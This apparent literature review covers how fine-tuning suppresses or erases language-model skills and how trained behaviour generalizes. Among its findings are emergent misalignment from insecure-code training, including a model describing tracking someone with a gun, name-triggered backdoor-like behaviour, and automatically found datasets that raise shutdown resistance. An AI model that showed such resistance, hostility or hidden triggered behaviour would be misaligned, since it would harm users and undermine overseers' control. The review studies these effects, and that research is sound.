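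Jiang and colleagues (2024) wrote each test item in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model continues a text such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the instruction form, the prompt tells the model to choose from numbered options, and the right output is the number next to Tokyo. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on six tasks, one after another, including summarizing meetings, completing Python code and solving math problems. They tested it on four question sets not used in training.

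By the end, accuracy on the instruction form had fallen by an average of 10.2 points, while accuracy on the knowledge form had risen by 1.9. The model evidently still had the facts. But the instruction form also requires matching an answer to its label, and the drop alone could mean that the model had lost this skill.

The vector experiment makes it less likely that the skill was lost. After the six tasks, the model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 3 percent without examples and 15 percent with ten. Guessing among the five options would give 20 percent, so the model had probably stopped choosing an option on most questions. Adding the vector from the original model raised accuracy to 49 percent, and a vector extracted from the tuned model raised it to 47 percent. So the tuned model still formed a usable representation of the task when it read worked examples, even though it then answered most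 questions wrong.

This is the clearest case of a suppressed skill in either study, but it comes from one test on one model.

### Further tuning of four chat models

In the 2025 study, which covers more models, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of tasks from SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with instructions written by experts. Some sequences contained only classification tasks, some only generation tasks, and some both. The models had already gone through instruction tuning, so the results concern further training, not the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

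The table shows how the average score on four other tests changed over the whole sequence. The tests cover choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag), common sense, following general instructions and counting objects.

| Model | Classification, no examples | Classification, five examples | Generation, no examples | Generation, five examples | Mixture, no examples | Mixture, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
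| Llama 2 7B | −4.5 | −19.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 | −3.4 | −12.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | +2.4 | −4.9 | −5.1 | −12.2 | +4.7 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | −5.2 | −8.6 | −10.7 | −16.3 | −10.2 | −12.8 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.8 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −12.7 | −1.2 | −8.3 |

In all twelve comparisons, the models lost more when the prompt contained five examples than when it contained none. This counts against the simplest version of the selection account, in which an example leads the model to select the right task. In the most striking case, Llama 2 7B could still do much of HellaSwag after the classification sequence, scoring 47.4 without examples, but it scored only 24.2 with five, about what guessing among the four options would give.

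Jiang and colleagues propose that tuning also distorts how the model infers a task from examples. In the formula, the examples are part of $x$, so tuning can change how they affect $P(t\mid x)$. Llama2-chat's poorer translations with one example fit this explanation. This explanation also weakens a popular test for whether a model still has a skill. If worked examples revive the skill, the model still had it, but it may also have a skill that the examples fail to revive.

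Some scores recovered without any training on the task being scored. During the generation sequence, Llama 2 7B's score for counting objects fell to 67 percent of its original value after the second task and reached 122 percent two tasks later. An erased skill would not normally come back unless the model happened to relearn it from the later tasks.

#### Adding and subtracting vectors

The function vectors changed along with the scores. For HellaSwag during one generation sequence, the similarity between the current vector and the original one correlated with performance ($R^2$ = 0.873). The models also tended to forget more when the new training task's vector was unlike the test task's. These are correlations, so Jiang and colleagues also intervened on the activations.

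They first added the test task's original vector, which raised HellaSwag scores by an average of 7.3 points in one set of results. They tried five layers and reported the best, which inflates the gain somewhat. A larger problem is that adding a vector can help even without extra tuning, as it did on CommonsenseQA, so a gain might not mean that the vector restored what tuning had suppressed.

Subtraction gives stronger evidence. When the researchers subtracted the vector of the task the model had just been trained on, its HellaSwag score rose from 39.5 to 49.1 in one case. That vector came from a different task, so removing it couldn't have taught the model to do HellaSwag, and the task it had just been trained on must have been interfering. Since none of the four original models scored below 57.9, the subtraction recovered at most about half of the loss.

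Jiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting comes mostly from activating the wrong function and that the old function remains in the model. Their experiments support the first claim better than the second. Interference from the wrong function explains a substantial part of the loss, but the rest could be either erased skill or interference that a single vector is too simple to remove.

#### Training that protects the vectors

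If tuning does its damage by shifting task representations, keeping them steady should prevent it. Jiang and colleagues added two penalties to the ordinary training loss $\ell_{\text{LM}}$:

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{LM}}+\alpha_1\sum_{(l,k)\in S}\left\lVert h^{\text{old}}_{lk}(x)-h_{lk}(x)\right\rVert+\alpha_2\,\mathrm{KL}\left[P(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{old}+\theta_T}(\cdot\mid x)\right]$$

The sum covers the set $S$ of heads that make up the function vector, and it penalizes the model when these heads' outputs drift from what they were before training on the current task. The last term compares the model's output probabilities with those of the earlier model with the training task's vector added. This encourages the model to learn the new task by using the function it already has.

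After ordinary training on the classification sequence, Llama 2 7B averaged 45.8 over six tests without examples and 27.7 with five examples. With the penalties, the averages were 49.8 and 53.2, almost the same as the original model's 49.9 and 54.4. Performance on the trained tasks improved by 1.7 points. But the penalties lowered Mistral's score without examples by 2.4 points on the mixed sequence, and one combination of the penalties with another technique lowered Llama 2 7B's performance on the trained tasks by 8.8 points.

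The 2024 method was simpler. Jiang and colleagues added the instruction vector to the model's activations at the start of training and gradually reduced its strength to zero. They also applied a similar penalty to the outputs. After the six-task sequence, the model averaged 54.8 on other tests without examples in the prompt, compared with 48.7 under ordinary training and 52.8 for the original model. With examples, it averaged 45.9, compared with 26.7 under ordinary training and 54.3 for the original model. The researchers acknowledge that the method mostly didn't protect skills the model had learned during tuning.

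Both the selection account and the erasure account predict these gains. The penalties hold the model close to its earlier state, which would also stop new training from overwriting an old skill. An older technique that keeps outputs close to the earlier model's, without using task vectors, preserved performance on the other tests about as well (52.7 and 54.4). However, the model learned the new tasks much less well with that technique, averaging 34.7 on them instead of 47.6.

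### Where a model settles on translating

If a model first selects a task and then does it, there should be a layer after which it no longer needs the instruction. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) looked for this layer in translation between English and French. They tested GPT-Neo, BLOOM, and base and chat versions of Llama 7B. The prompts contained five example translations, with or without an instruction, and marked the text only with "Q:" and "A:".

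From a chosen layer upward, the researchers blocked the model from attending to the examples, and in some runs to the instruction as well. When both were blocked, those layers could use only the sentence and whatever the lower layers had already added to its representation. The researchers then moved the starting layer up one step at a time.

When they blocked the context from an early layer, the models barely translated at all. In the middle layers, moving the block up produced jumps of more than 20 BLEU, and after that it made little difference. Both Llama versions reached this plateau around layer 18 of 32 for English to French and around layer 14 for French to English. (In their general results, Sia and colleagues put the Llama plateau at layers 13 to 15, so these numbers are approximate.)

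The researchers also blocked attention to the sentence being translated, to check whether the models had simply finished reading everything by then. This continued to hurt translation until much higher layers, so the models were still reading the sentence after they had stopped needing the examples. This is good evidence that recognizing the task and carrying it out are partly separate stages.

Instruction tuning didn't noticeably move the plateau. The chat model did better than the base model at the earlier layers when it still had access to the instruction but not the examples, as expected of a model trained to follow instructions. At least in this pair of models, tuning doesn't seem to have changed the basic process of recognizing a translation task.

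The comparison doesn't show how a tuned model goes wrong. The sentences came from FLORES, a standard translation test, and the researchers didn't select questions that the model might answer instead of translating. They also ran the chat model without its usual format, which can shift attention away from the user's text.

### Traces on unrelated text

When a model responds to every prompt in its training format, its last training task seems to stay active whatever the prompt. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a similar effect in models' internal activations. They examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had been trained on documents about a single invented fact, and others on bad advice, a word-guessing game or number sequences that produced a preference for cats.

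The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they took the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i)-h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

The researchers then identified the tokens most closely related to this difference. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary". The link to baking was even clearer when they added a scaled-up copy of the difference during generation. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a method for making cakes.

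With access to these results and five chances to question the models, GPT-5 identified at least the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. Without the results, it did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 chances.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose, so the model had been using this component. On ordinary text, the loss fell for a Qwen and a Llama model, so the component had been hurting them there. The result for a Gemma model was unclear because replacing its activations along almost any direction did damage.

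These traces reflect subject matter more than a choice between tasks. But they show that narrow training can add something to a model's activations before the prompt contains any reason for it, and that removing it can improve performance elsewhere.

The researchers warn against applying the finding to chat models. In their tests, broad chat tuning left few or no detectable traces, and tuning for a specialized field left weaker traces. Adding one piece of ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents also reduced the traces considerably. The result helps explain why a model would answer "True" to every question, but it explains little about a broadly tuned model that answers "Paris".

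#### Hidden facts and eroded facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, distinguished a shift shared across memories from damage to individual ones. They trained a small model on facts about invented people in two groups, A and B, whose answers came from different sets of words. Then they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came only from B's set. The model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined. The model never saw A during fine-tuning, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse.

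The researchers split the change in the model's raw output scores $z_a$ for each old fact $a$ into two parts:

$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t)$$

The first part, $c(t)$, is the average change over all group-A facts of the same type, such as hometowns. The second, $v_a(t)$, is specific to one fact. After the researchers subtracted $c(t)$, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The new training had pushed the model toward B's answers in general, which hid the facts about A without removing them.

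They then tested a real model, OLMo 2 1B, on facts it had known before fine-tuning. Training on invented people again produced a collapse and a recovery. Training on real products caused a decline that never reversed by itself, but most of the old facts came back when the researchers removed the single strongest direction from each weight update. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

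Palit and colleagues studied facts and tested only one pretrained model. Their result supports both explanations. The model quickly loses access to facts through a shared shift, and the facts also erode slowly in a way that removing the shift can't repair.

### Evidence of real loss

The evidence that a skill has been erased would be strong if the model's internal representation of it had decayed, the model couldn't use it even to make sense of its context, and relearning it took much longer than if it had only been suppressed.

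Luo and colleagues ran these checks on a small model that they had trained on English and French text and then fine-tuned only on English. The model almost stopped writing French long before step 100. Until about step 100, however, its representations still distinguished coherent French from French with the words shuffled, and it could still use a French passage to predict the English that followed. Both abilities then declined. The model recovered its French immediately when the researchers put French back into the training data before this decline, but far less readily when they did so afterward. A test of English and Turkish gave similar results.

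Their experiments with an artificial grammar suggest why suppression is faster. Adam, the training method they used, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. The pressure to stop producing the old output always points the same way, so after $t$ steps it has moved a weight by about $\eta t$. Random noise in the training batches keeps changing direction, so it moves the weight by only about $\eta\sqrt t$. The number of steps needed for a given shift is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ under steady pressure and to $1/\eta^2$ under noise. In the experiments, the time until suppression scaled as $1/\eta$, and the time until the representations decayed scaled as $1/\eta^2$. If this holds more generally, halving the learning rate would double the time until a behavior disappears and quadruple the time until the underlying ability is lost.

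There is also evidence of real loss in ordinary instruction tuning. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, tuned two Llama 2 base models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions, for ten passes through the data. At different points they copied each model and briefly trained the copy on web text resembling its original training data. This restored the copy's ability to predict plain text to about the base model's level. They then tested the copy's knowledge with two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and ARC.

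In the early stage, the restored copies did as well as the base model or better, so any earlier drop came from the change in text style. After about four passes for the 7-billion-parameter model and two for the 13-billion-parameter one, the restored copies did worse than the base model. Zhang and colleagues call the early stage "pseudo forgetting" and the later one "actual forgetting". By this measure, the larger model started losing knowledge sooner.

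This is the most direct evidence that instruction tuning erases skills, but the losses were small. The 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores ranged from about 41 to 47 percent. A single pass through web text might also be too little to restore every skill that remains in a heavily tuned model. And both exams are multiple-choice, so a problem with that format could look like lost knowledge, as it did in the instruction-vector study. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a tuned model retains every skill it fails to show. OpenAI trained InstructGPT for 16 passes, well beyond either turning point, although the models and data were different.

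### The missing translation test

None of these studies directly tests a model that answers a question it should translate. The closest evidence comes from the IHEval translation task, where Llama 3.1 8B did much worse when the math problem was in its own message, although it could translate the same problems otherwise. If the model was solving the problems instead, this favors the view that it selected the wrong task rather than lost the ability to translate.

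Researchers could test fairly simply whether a chat model has lost the skill of translation or is selecting the wrong task. They could extract a translation vector from prompts that contain only statements and their German translations, then add it to the model's activations on questions it had answered instead of translating. If the model then translated the questions into German, it had kept the skill and selected the wrong task. If it tried to translate but did worse than its base version with the same vector, it had also lost some of the skill.

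## How far trained behaviour spreads beyond its training data

No dataset covers everything users ask for, so developers count on instruction tuning to carry over to new requests. FLAN, for example, improved on kinds of task that its training had left out. A model that answers a question it should translate is also carrying trained behaviour over to a new case, but one where the behaviour is wrong. Experiments with deliberately poor training data help explain why this unwanted habit tends to develop along with the useful ability to handle new requests.

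### Instruction following without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed parts of the usual training to see what a base model needs in order to follow instructions. They worked with Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, and with LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions and carefully chosen responses. In their first experiment they deleted the instructions and trained on the responses alone, which they call response tuning. With $R_i$ for a response and $\varnothing$ for an empty prompt, the loss is

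$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i \log p_\theta(R_i\mid\varnothing)$$

Nothing in this loss connects a response to the instruction it belongs to.

The team compared each model with a version of the same base model given ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. Both responded to the general requests in AlpacaEval, a standard test, and another language model picked the better response, with an adjustment for length. Two equally good models would each win 50 percent of the time. The response-tuned Llama won 43.3 percent, and the untuned base model won 2.4 percent. The figures for OLMo were 43.7 and 4.7 percent.

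The model could have learned the connection between instructions and responses from responses that begin by restating the instruction. But fewer than 10 percent of LIMA's responses do this, and OLMo's win rate was still 43.3 percent after the researchers removed most of the restatements.

The more likely explanation is that base models can already match responses to instructions. Hewitt and colleagues gave the models an instruction with two good responses, one written for that instruction and one for a different instruction. The Llama base model assigned the higher probability to the right response 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for the tuned model. A base model fails to produce the right response because other continuations, such as a further instruction, are more probable than either response. Response tuning makes text that looks like a response more probable in general,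 and the model's existing ranking then favours the right one.

#### Training on poems

In the second experiment, each model was trained with instructions, but all of one kind. The poetry data, for example, consisted of 571 requests for a poem with a given title, each followed by the poem. The table gives the models' win rates against ordinary instruction tuning.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B, % | OLMo 7B, % |
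|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| School math problems | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

When a user asked how the US states got their names, the poetry-tuned model explained it instead of writing a poem. Small traces of the training carried over. The recipe-tuned model began its answer with a hyphen, as every recipe in its data began, and the math-tuned model ended many responses with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its data end. The full style of the math data appeared only when the instruction closely resembled a math problem. The exceptions were the chess-tuned models, which responded to almost everything with a chess game.

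This seems at first to conflict with the mT5 result, in which the model answered "True" or "False" to trivia questions after training on one task. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the chess format took over because nearly all games open with one of a few moves, which makes the start of the response very predictable. The start is also very predictable when a task permits only two labels. Another reason for the difference is that the researchers tried between 5 and 20 passes through each dataset and kept the number that gave the best results on a separate set of general instructions, which favours runs in which the practised format had not taken over. The experiment is good evidence that narrow training can produce general instruction following, but it doesn't show how often this happens without such selection. The poetry-tuned models also lost more than three quarters of their comparisons.

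#### Three rules

Hewitt and colleagues then did without training altogether. They wrote three rules that score every possible next token $w$ after the text $x$ so far, turned the scores into probabilities, and multiplied these by the base model's:

$$p(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule raises the probability of stopping as the response gets longer. Another lowers the probability of any token already in the response. The last changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. For example, it makes "I" and "We" less likely because base models often start mistaken refusals with them.

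With these rules the Llama base model won 24.4 percent of its comparisons, slightly more than any of the Llama models trained on one task. Removing any of the three rules lowered the win rate, to 10.4 percent without the rule about stopping, 14.3 percent without the one about repetition and 16.3 percent without the word changes. The researchers tuned the rules by hand, and they say that only one of the three sample answers they print is really good. Still, none of the rules refers to the instruction, so any connection between instruction and response must come from the base model.

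These base models may have seen instruction data during pretraining, which would make the results less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues can't rule this out for Llama 2, but OLMo's developers did not intentionally include such data, and the results for OLMo are similar.

I think the response-tuning result matters most for the translation failure. A model that never saw an instruction in training could not have learned there that "Translate into German" should take precedence over the question that follows. Its output depends on how the base model already ranks the possible responses. If "Paris" ranks above the German translation of the question, then making responses more probable in general will lead the model to answer "Paris", even if no training example teaches it to do so. This is a conjecture, since Hewitt and colleagues did not test it.

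### Instructions in other languages

Instruction following also spreads from one language to another. InstructGPT's training data was almost entirely in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the model could follow instructions in other languages but often replied in English. The training data accounts for both behaviours, because when every instruction and response is in English, "reply in the user's language" and "reply in English" fit the data equally well. In the same way, a model trained only on translation into French could ignore the name of the target language without doing worse in training.

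If that is right, a little data in other languages should be enough to separate the two rules, and later work suggests that it is. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich reported in 2023 that tuning in two or three languages was enough for good transfer to others, as long as pretraining had included enough of the target language. The benefit was largest in open-ended tasks such as chat, where the reply has to match the language of the request. Shaham and colleagues found in 2024 that adding 40 examples in other languages to an English dataset substantially improved instruction following, both in those languages and in languages absent from the tuning data.

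### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Training can also change behavior that has no obvious connection with the task. The best-known case is emergent misalignment (Betley et al., 2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model then sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. How often it did this depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team picked after seeing the results, and 6 percent on the 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

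Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained two versions of each open model, one on 5,400 examples of insecure code and one on secure code. They then had each version complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal of trust, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

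The secure-code version is a good control because its dataset is similar to the insecure-code dataset in format and subject. Any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe, so only the difference between the two versions counts as emergent misalignment.

GPT-4o showed the effect, with misalignment higher by 13.4 percentage points on the sentence test. Of the 12 open models, only the large versions of DeepSeek (671 billion parameters) and Qwen (235 billion) showed it in both training runs. DeepSeek's average score was 3.1 points below that of its secure-code version in one run and 4.4 points below in the other, while Qwen's was 1.0 and 1.2 points below that of its own secure-code version. Three more models showed a significant difference in only one run. Larger models were more prone to the effect (a correlation of 0.67), though two runs per model is not many for a result that varies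 this much between runs.

Misalignment came late in DeepSeek's first run. By step 8 of 40, the model had learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill but was not yet significantly more misaligned than its secure-code version. mT5, by contrast, adopted the training format before it had learned much about the task. The two effects probably arise in different ways, although a small difference in misalignment may already have existed at step 8.

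How far trained behaviour spreads also depends on the training data and on which part of the model the training changes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that datasets of bad medical, sports and financial advice were very similar to one another and generally far from insecure code, which suggests that results for one kind of data may not hold for another. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that an unsafe persona spread to other subjects more steeply when fine-tuning changed only the earlier layers. The choice of layers made little difference for a sycophantic persona.

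### Old names for birds

In another 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues used harmless training data. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. The model began to answer unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century. The effect was much weaker in open models.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a way to make two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b, sound like the nineteenth century on general questions after training on outdated bird names. They put the name Michael in front of each training request that was answered with an outdated bird name. They then added requests from James or Alice, answered with bird names from the same book that are still in use. They tested the models with ten general questions and had a language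 model judge whether each response sounded like the nineteenth century.

When trained only on the 600 outdated examples, the models gave outdated names in at most 10 percent of responses to Michael. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with current names, the share rose to 71.9 percent for Qwen and 77.3 percent for Gemma, while it stayed low for other users. More training does not explain the rise, because the share was 7.7 percent when Gemma trained on the same number of examples for the same number of steps, but with only 100 outdated names.

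Surprisingly, adding harmless examples makes the effect stronger. Clarke and colleagues suggest that in the outdated examples alone, the name Michael always appears with a request for a bird, so the model can link the old-fashioned style to bird requests and not use it elsewhere. Once the data includes other users who ask for birds and get current names, only "Michael" still predicts the style. The contrast in the data therefore determines what triggers the behavior, much as training on a mixture of tasks taught mT5 to look at the prompt before responding with a label.

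### Good responses in the wrong context

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, studied a kind of spread closer to the translation failure. Every response in their training data is appropriate in its context, and the harm comes from giving a similar response in a different context. For example, advising a researcher to keep all the data from an experiment is sensible, but advising the maker of a phone app to keep all its users' personal data may not be.

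The team built three datasets of this type with GPT-5.6 Sol, each with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. One pairs the selection of farm animals by sex with questions about the treatment of men and women. Another pairs research data with private data. The third pairs factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs, with questions about people's safety. A second OpenAI model judged the responses. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses before training, after training on the matching dataset, and after training on whichever of the other two datasets led to the higher percentage.

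| Test and model | Before | Matching data | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality, Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | 34.4 | 2.0 |
| Gender equality, Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 29.2 | 2.3 |
| Gender equality, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0 | 43.6 | 5.3 |
| Gender equality, Llama 3 8B | 3.4 | 51.1 | 3.4 |
| Privacy, Qwen3-4B | 1.0 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Privacy, Qwen3-8B | 0.2 | 15.3 | 3.6 |
| Privacy, Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 |
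| Privacy, Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 28.2 | 7.6 |
| Physical safety, Qwen3-4B | 6.9 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| Physical safety, Qwen3-8B | 6.3 | 17.0 | 6.7 |
| Physical safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 25.8 | 31.4 | 20.9 |
| Physical safety, Llama 3 8B | 20.9 | 27.2 | 11.7 |

The last column is the control. The other datasets mostly did very little damage, whereas they would have done about as much as the matching one if any fine-tuning of this sort made the models worse. The models also stayed at 2 percent or below on the questions used to detect emergent misalignment, so a general safety test would probably have missed the problem.

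These rates show what can happen, not how often it does, because the researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions. Rewording the test questions lowered the rates on the privacy test but left them well above where they started. The researchers also looked for the effect in Dolly, an existing instruction dataset, by picking out 391 examples that involve choosing among options, such as which vehicle to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tire. Models trained on these examples gave more unfair answers about which job applicants to avoid than models trained on 391 random examples from Dolly.

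Bakman and colleagues trace the confusion to how the models represent the questions. Before fine-tuning, the representations of the test questions were almost as close to those of the training questions as the training questions were to one another. Fine-tuning then shifted both in similar directions. When the researchers applied the average shift of the training questions to the untuned model, it gave more misaligned answers to the test questions than it did after a random shift. In another round of fine-tuning, they subtracted the average representation of the test questions from that of the training questions, which reduced misalignment in most cases. The model also fit the training data somewhat less well, with a loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94.

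Likewise, a model should answer a question when the user wants to know the answer, but not when the user wants it translated into German. The question is worded the same way in both cases, so the model may well represent it similarly. Nobody seems to have checked this for translation, but the same methods would apply directly.

### Behaviors that arrive in pairs

A model can also learn a connection between two behaviors just from documents that describe them. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated traits, mixed them with ordinary web text, and trained models to predict them, as in pretraining. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and responses that showed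 only the first trait.

After both stages, the models showed the second trait in 23 to 93 percent of responses to questions designed to reveal it, across three characters and two models (Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B). The rate was 0 percent after either the documents or the fine-tuning alone. For example, after both stages, a model that had learned only to explain science like a rubber duck urged users to let their friendships lapse.

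Fine-tuning on a trait other than the one in the documents had much less effect. The Qwen model then showed the second trait in at most 10 percent of responses, compared with 49 to 93 percent after fine-tuning on the trait from the documents. An intermediate trait could also connect two others. When a second set of documents described a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style led the model to recommend whisky in 64 percent of responses. A system prompt asking for the first trait was also enough to bring out the second, at rates of 45 to 56 percent.

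However, the instructions for generating the documents required each text to present the two traits as an established pair. For a character who likes owls and acacia trees, the instructions specified that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The low rates after other fine-tuning may therefore also come from the documents. Ordinary pretraining text rarely states a pairing this firmly, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether couplings form in realistic data. But web text does pair questions with answers an enormous number of times, so a model could conceivably link sounding like a helpful assistant with answering every question.

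### Datasets with hidden side effects

In all of these cases, a person thought of an unusual dataset or came across one. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They chose eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving and acting distressed, and looked for datasets of about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and responses that cause a model trained on them to show one of these behaviors. Their main method has a language model write descriptions of possible datasets, trains a small Qwen model on data made from each, and modifies the most successful descriptions over many rounds.

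The search ended with 6,575 datasets. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The researchers kept a dataset only if the trained model showed the behavior more often than the untrained one, beyond the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval.

That is a weaker control than secure code or random examples from Dolly, because it doesn't separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. For example, of 64 datasets chosen for closer study, 67 percent increased the model's resistance to shutdown, although most had been built for something else. Ye and colleagues believe that fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with such prompts, where it had previously given disclaimers or stock refusals. Selection also inflates the count. The final check applied a stricter judge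 to the same stored responses, so a dataset that passed by luck the first time had a good chance of passing again.

The tests on other models are better evidence. The team trained five more models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on every dataset, and 72 percent of the datasets raised the behavior in all five. The rate was only 53 percent for the datasets whose effect three language models had all failed to guess. Many of the effects are small in absolute terms, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the same model again.

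People are poor at predicting how a tuning dataset will change a model's behaviour. Twenty-one machine learning researchers read samples of the data and guessed which of eight behaviours each dataset would bring out. In 63 percent of trials, they named a behaviour that the dataset did bring out. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent, because most datasets affect several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 percent, though much of its lead came from often answering "resisting shutdown". A developer who reads a tuning dataset and finds nothing wrong therefore learns fairly little about how the model will behave elsewhere.

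### Is answering the question a misgeneralized goal?

In AI safety, goal misgeneralization means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though its training rewarded the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with agents that learn video games from rewards. In one game, CoinRun, the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin, and it has to get past enemies and obstacles to do so. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

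In CoinRun, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, so the training could not separate the two goals. Ordinary question-and-answer data similarly does little to distinguish following the prompt from answering the question. Consistent with this explanation, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it.

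Whether the translation failure counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a broad one that doesn't require the model to have an inner goal or desire. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a better prompt or a little further training would get it to do the task well, but its behavior must fit some other goal. The paper gives InstructGPT as an example of a model that acquired the goal "be informative, even when harmful" instead of the intended goal of being helpful, truthful and harmless.

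Some translation failures probably meet this definition. A model that answers "Paris" instead of translating the question gives a fluent and correct response to the wrong task, and Llama 3.1 8B translated math problems well when the instruction and the problem were in the same message. A worked example in the prompt often corrects the error, which also fits the definition, because for Shah and colleagues this shows that the model still has the skill. Bakman and colleagues' aligned examples worked in the same way, removing nearly all of the context confusion in most of their tests.

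Worked examples in a prompt can also cause the problem. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, in which the model's first step is to get the missing values from the user. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" before giving the right answer, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. Of all their cases, this is the most similar to a chat model that answers because an answer is what usually comes next.

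The objection that a prompt is ambiguous is stronger for some prompts than for others. If a chat program shows the model an earlier translation and then a bare question from the user, a person might also wonder whether the user now wants the question answered rather than translated, so there is no clear failure to explain. Langosco and colleagues had the same difficulty with an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went to the gem, and they call this a misgeneralized goal only if the designer is assumed to have cared about lines. But a system message that says to translate whatever the user writes leaves little doubt, and several models did markedly worse under that instruction.

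The comparison is weakest in its use of the word "goal". Langosco and colleagues count behavior as goal-directed only if the pursuit of some reward explains it better than a fixed policy does, and they note that skills and goals are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a model learns from example responses. The CoinRun agent at least shows its goal over many moves, by reaching the end of levels it has never seen. A model that outputs "Paris" has taken only one step, which a habit of following questions with answers explains just as well as a goal does.

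The pattern of errors also looks more like a habit than a goal. When the source text included an instruction not to translate, Llama 3 answered the question far more often if its task was to translate into Russian than if it was to translate into German. If the model had the goal of answering questions, the target language should make little difference. It seems more likely that both responses were possible and small changes in the prompt determined which one the model gave. By contrast, one of Shah and colleagues' agents, which had learned to visit colored spheres by following an expert, kept following when they paired it with a partner that took the wrong order, even as its own observations showed the penalties mounting.

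The other failures fit goal misgeneralization less well. When mT5 responds "True" to a trivia question, it isn't doing any nontrivial task competently, so there is no substitute goal to attribute to it. Goal misgeneralization is also supposed to arise from correct training, but in emergent misalignment the training responses were bad.

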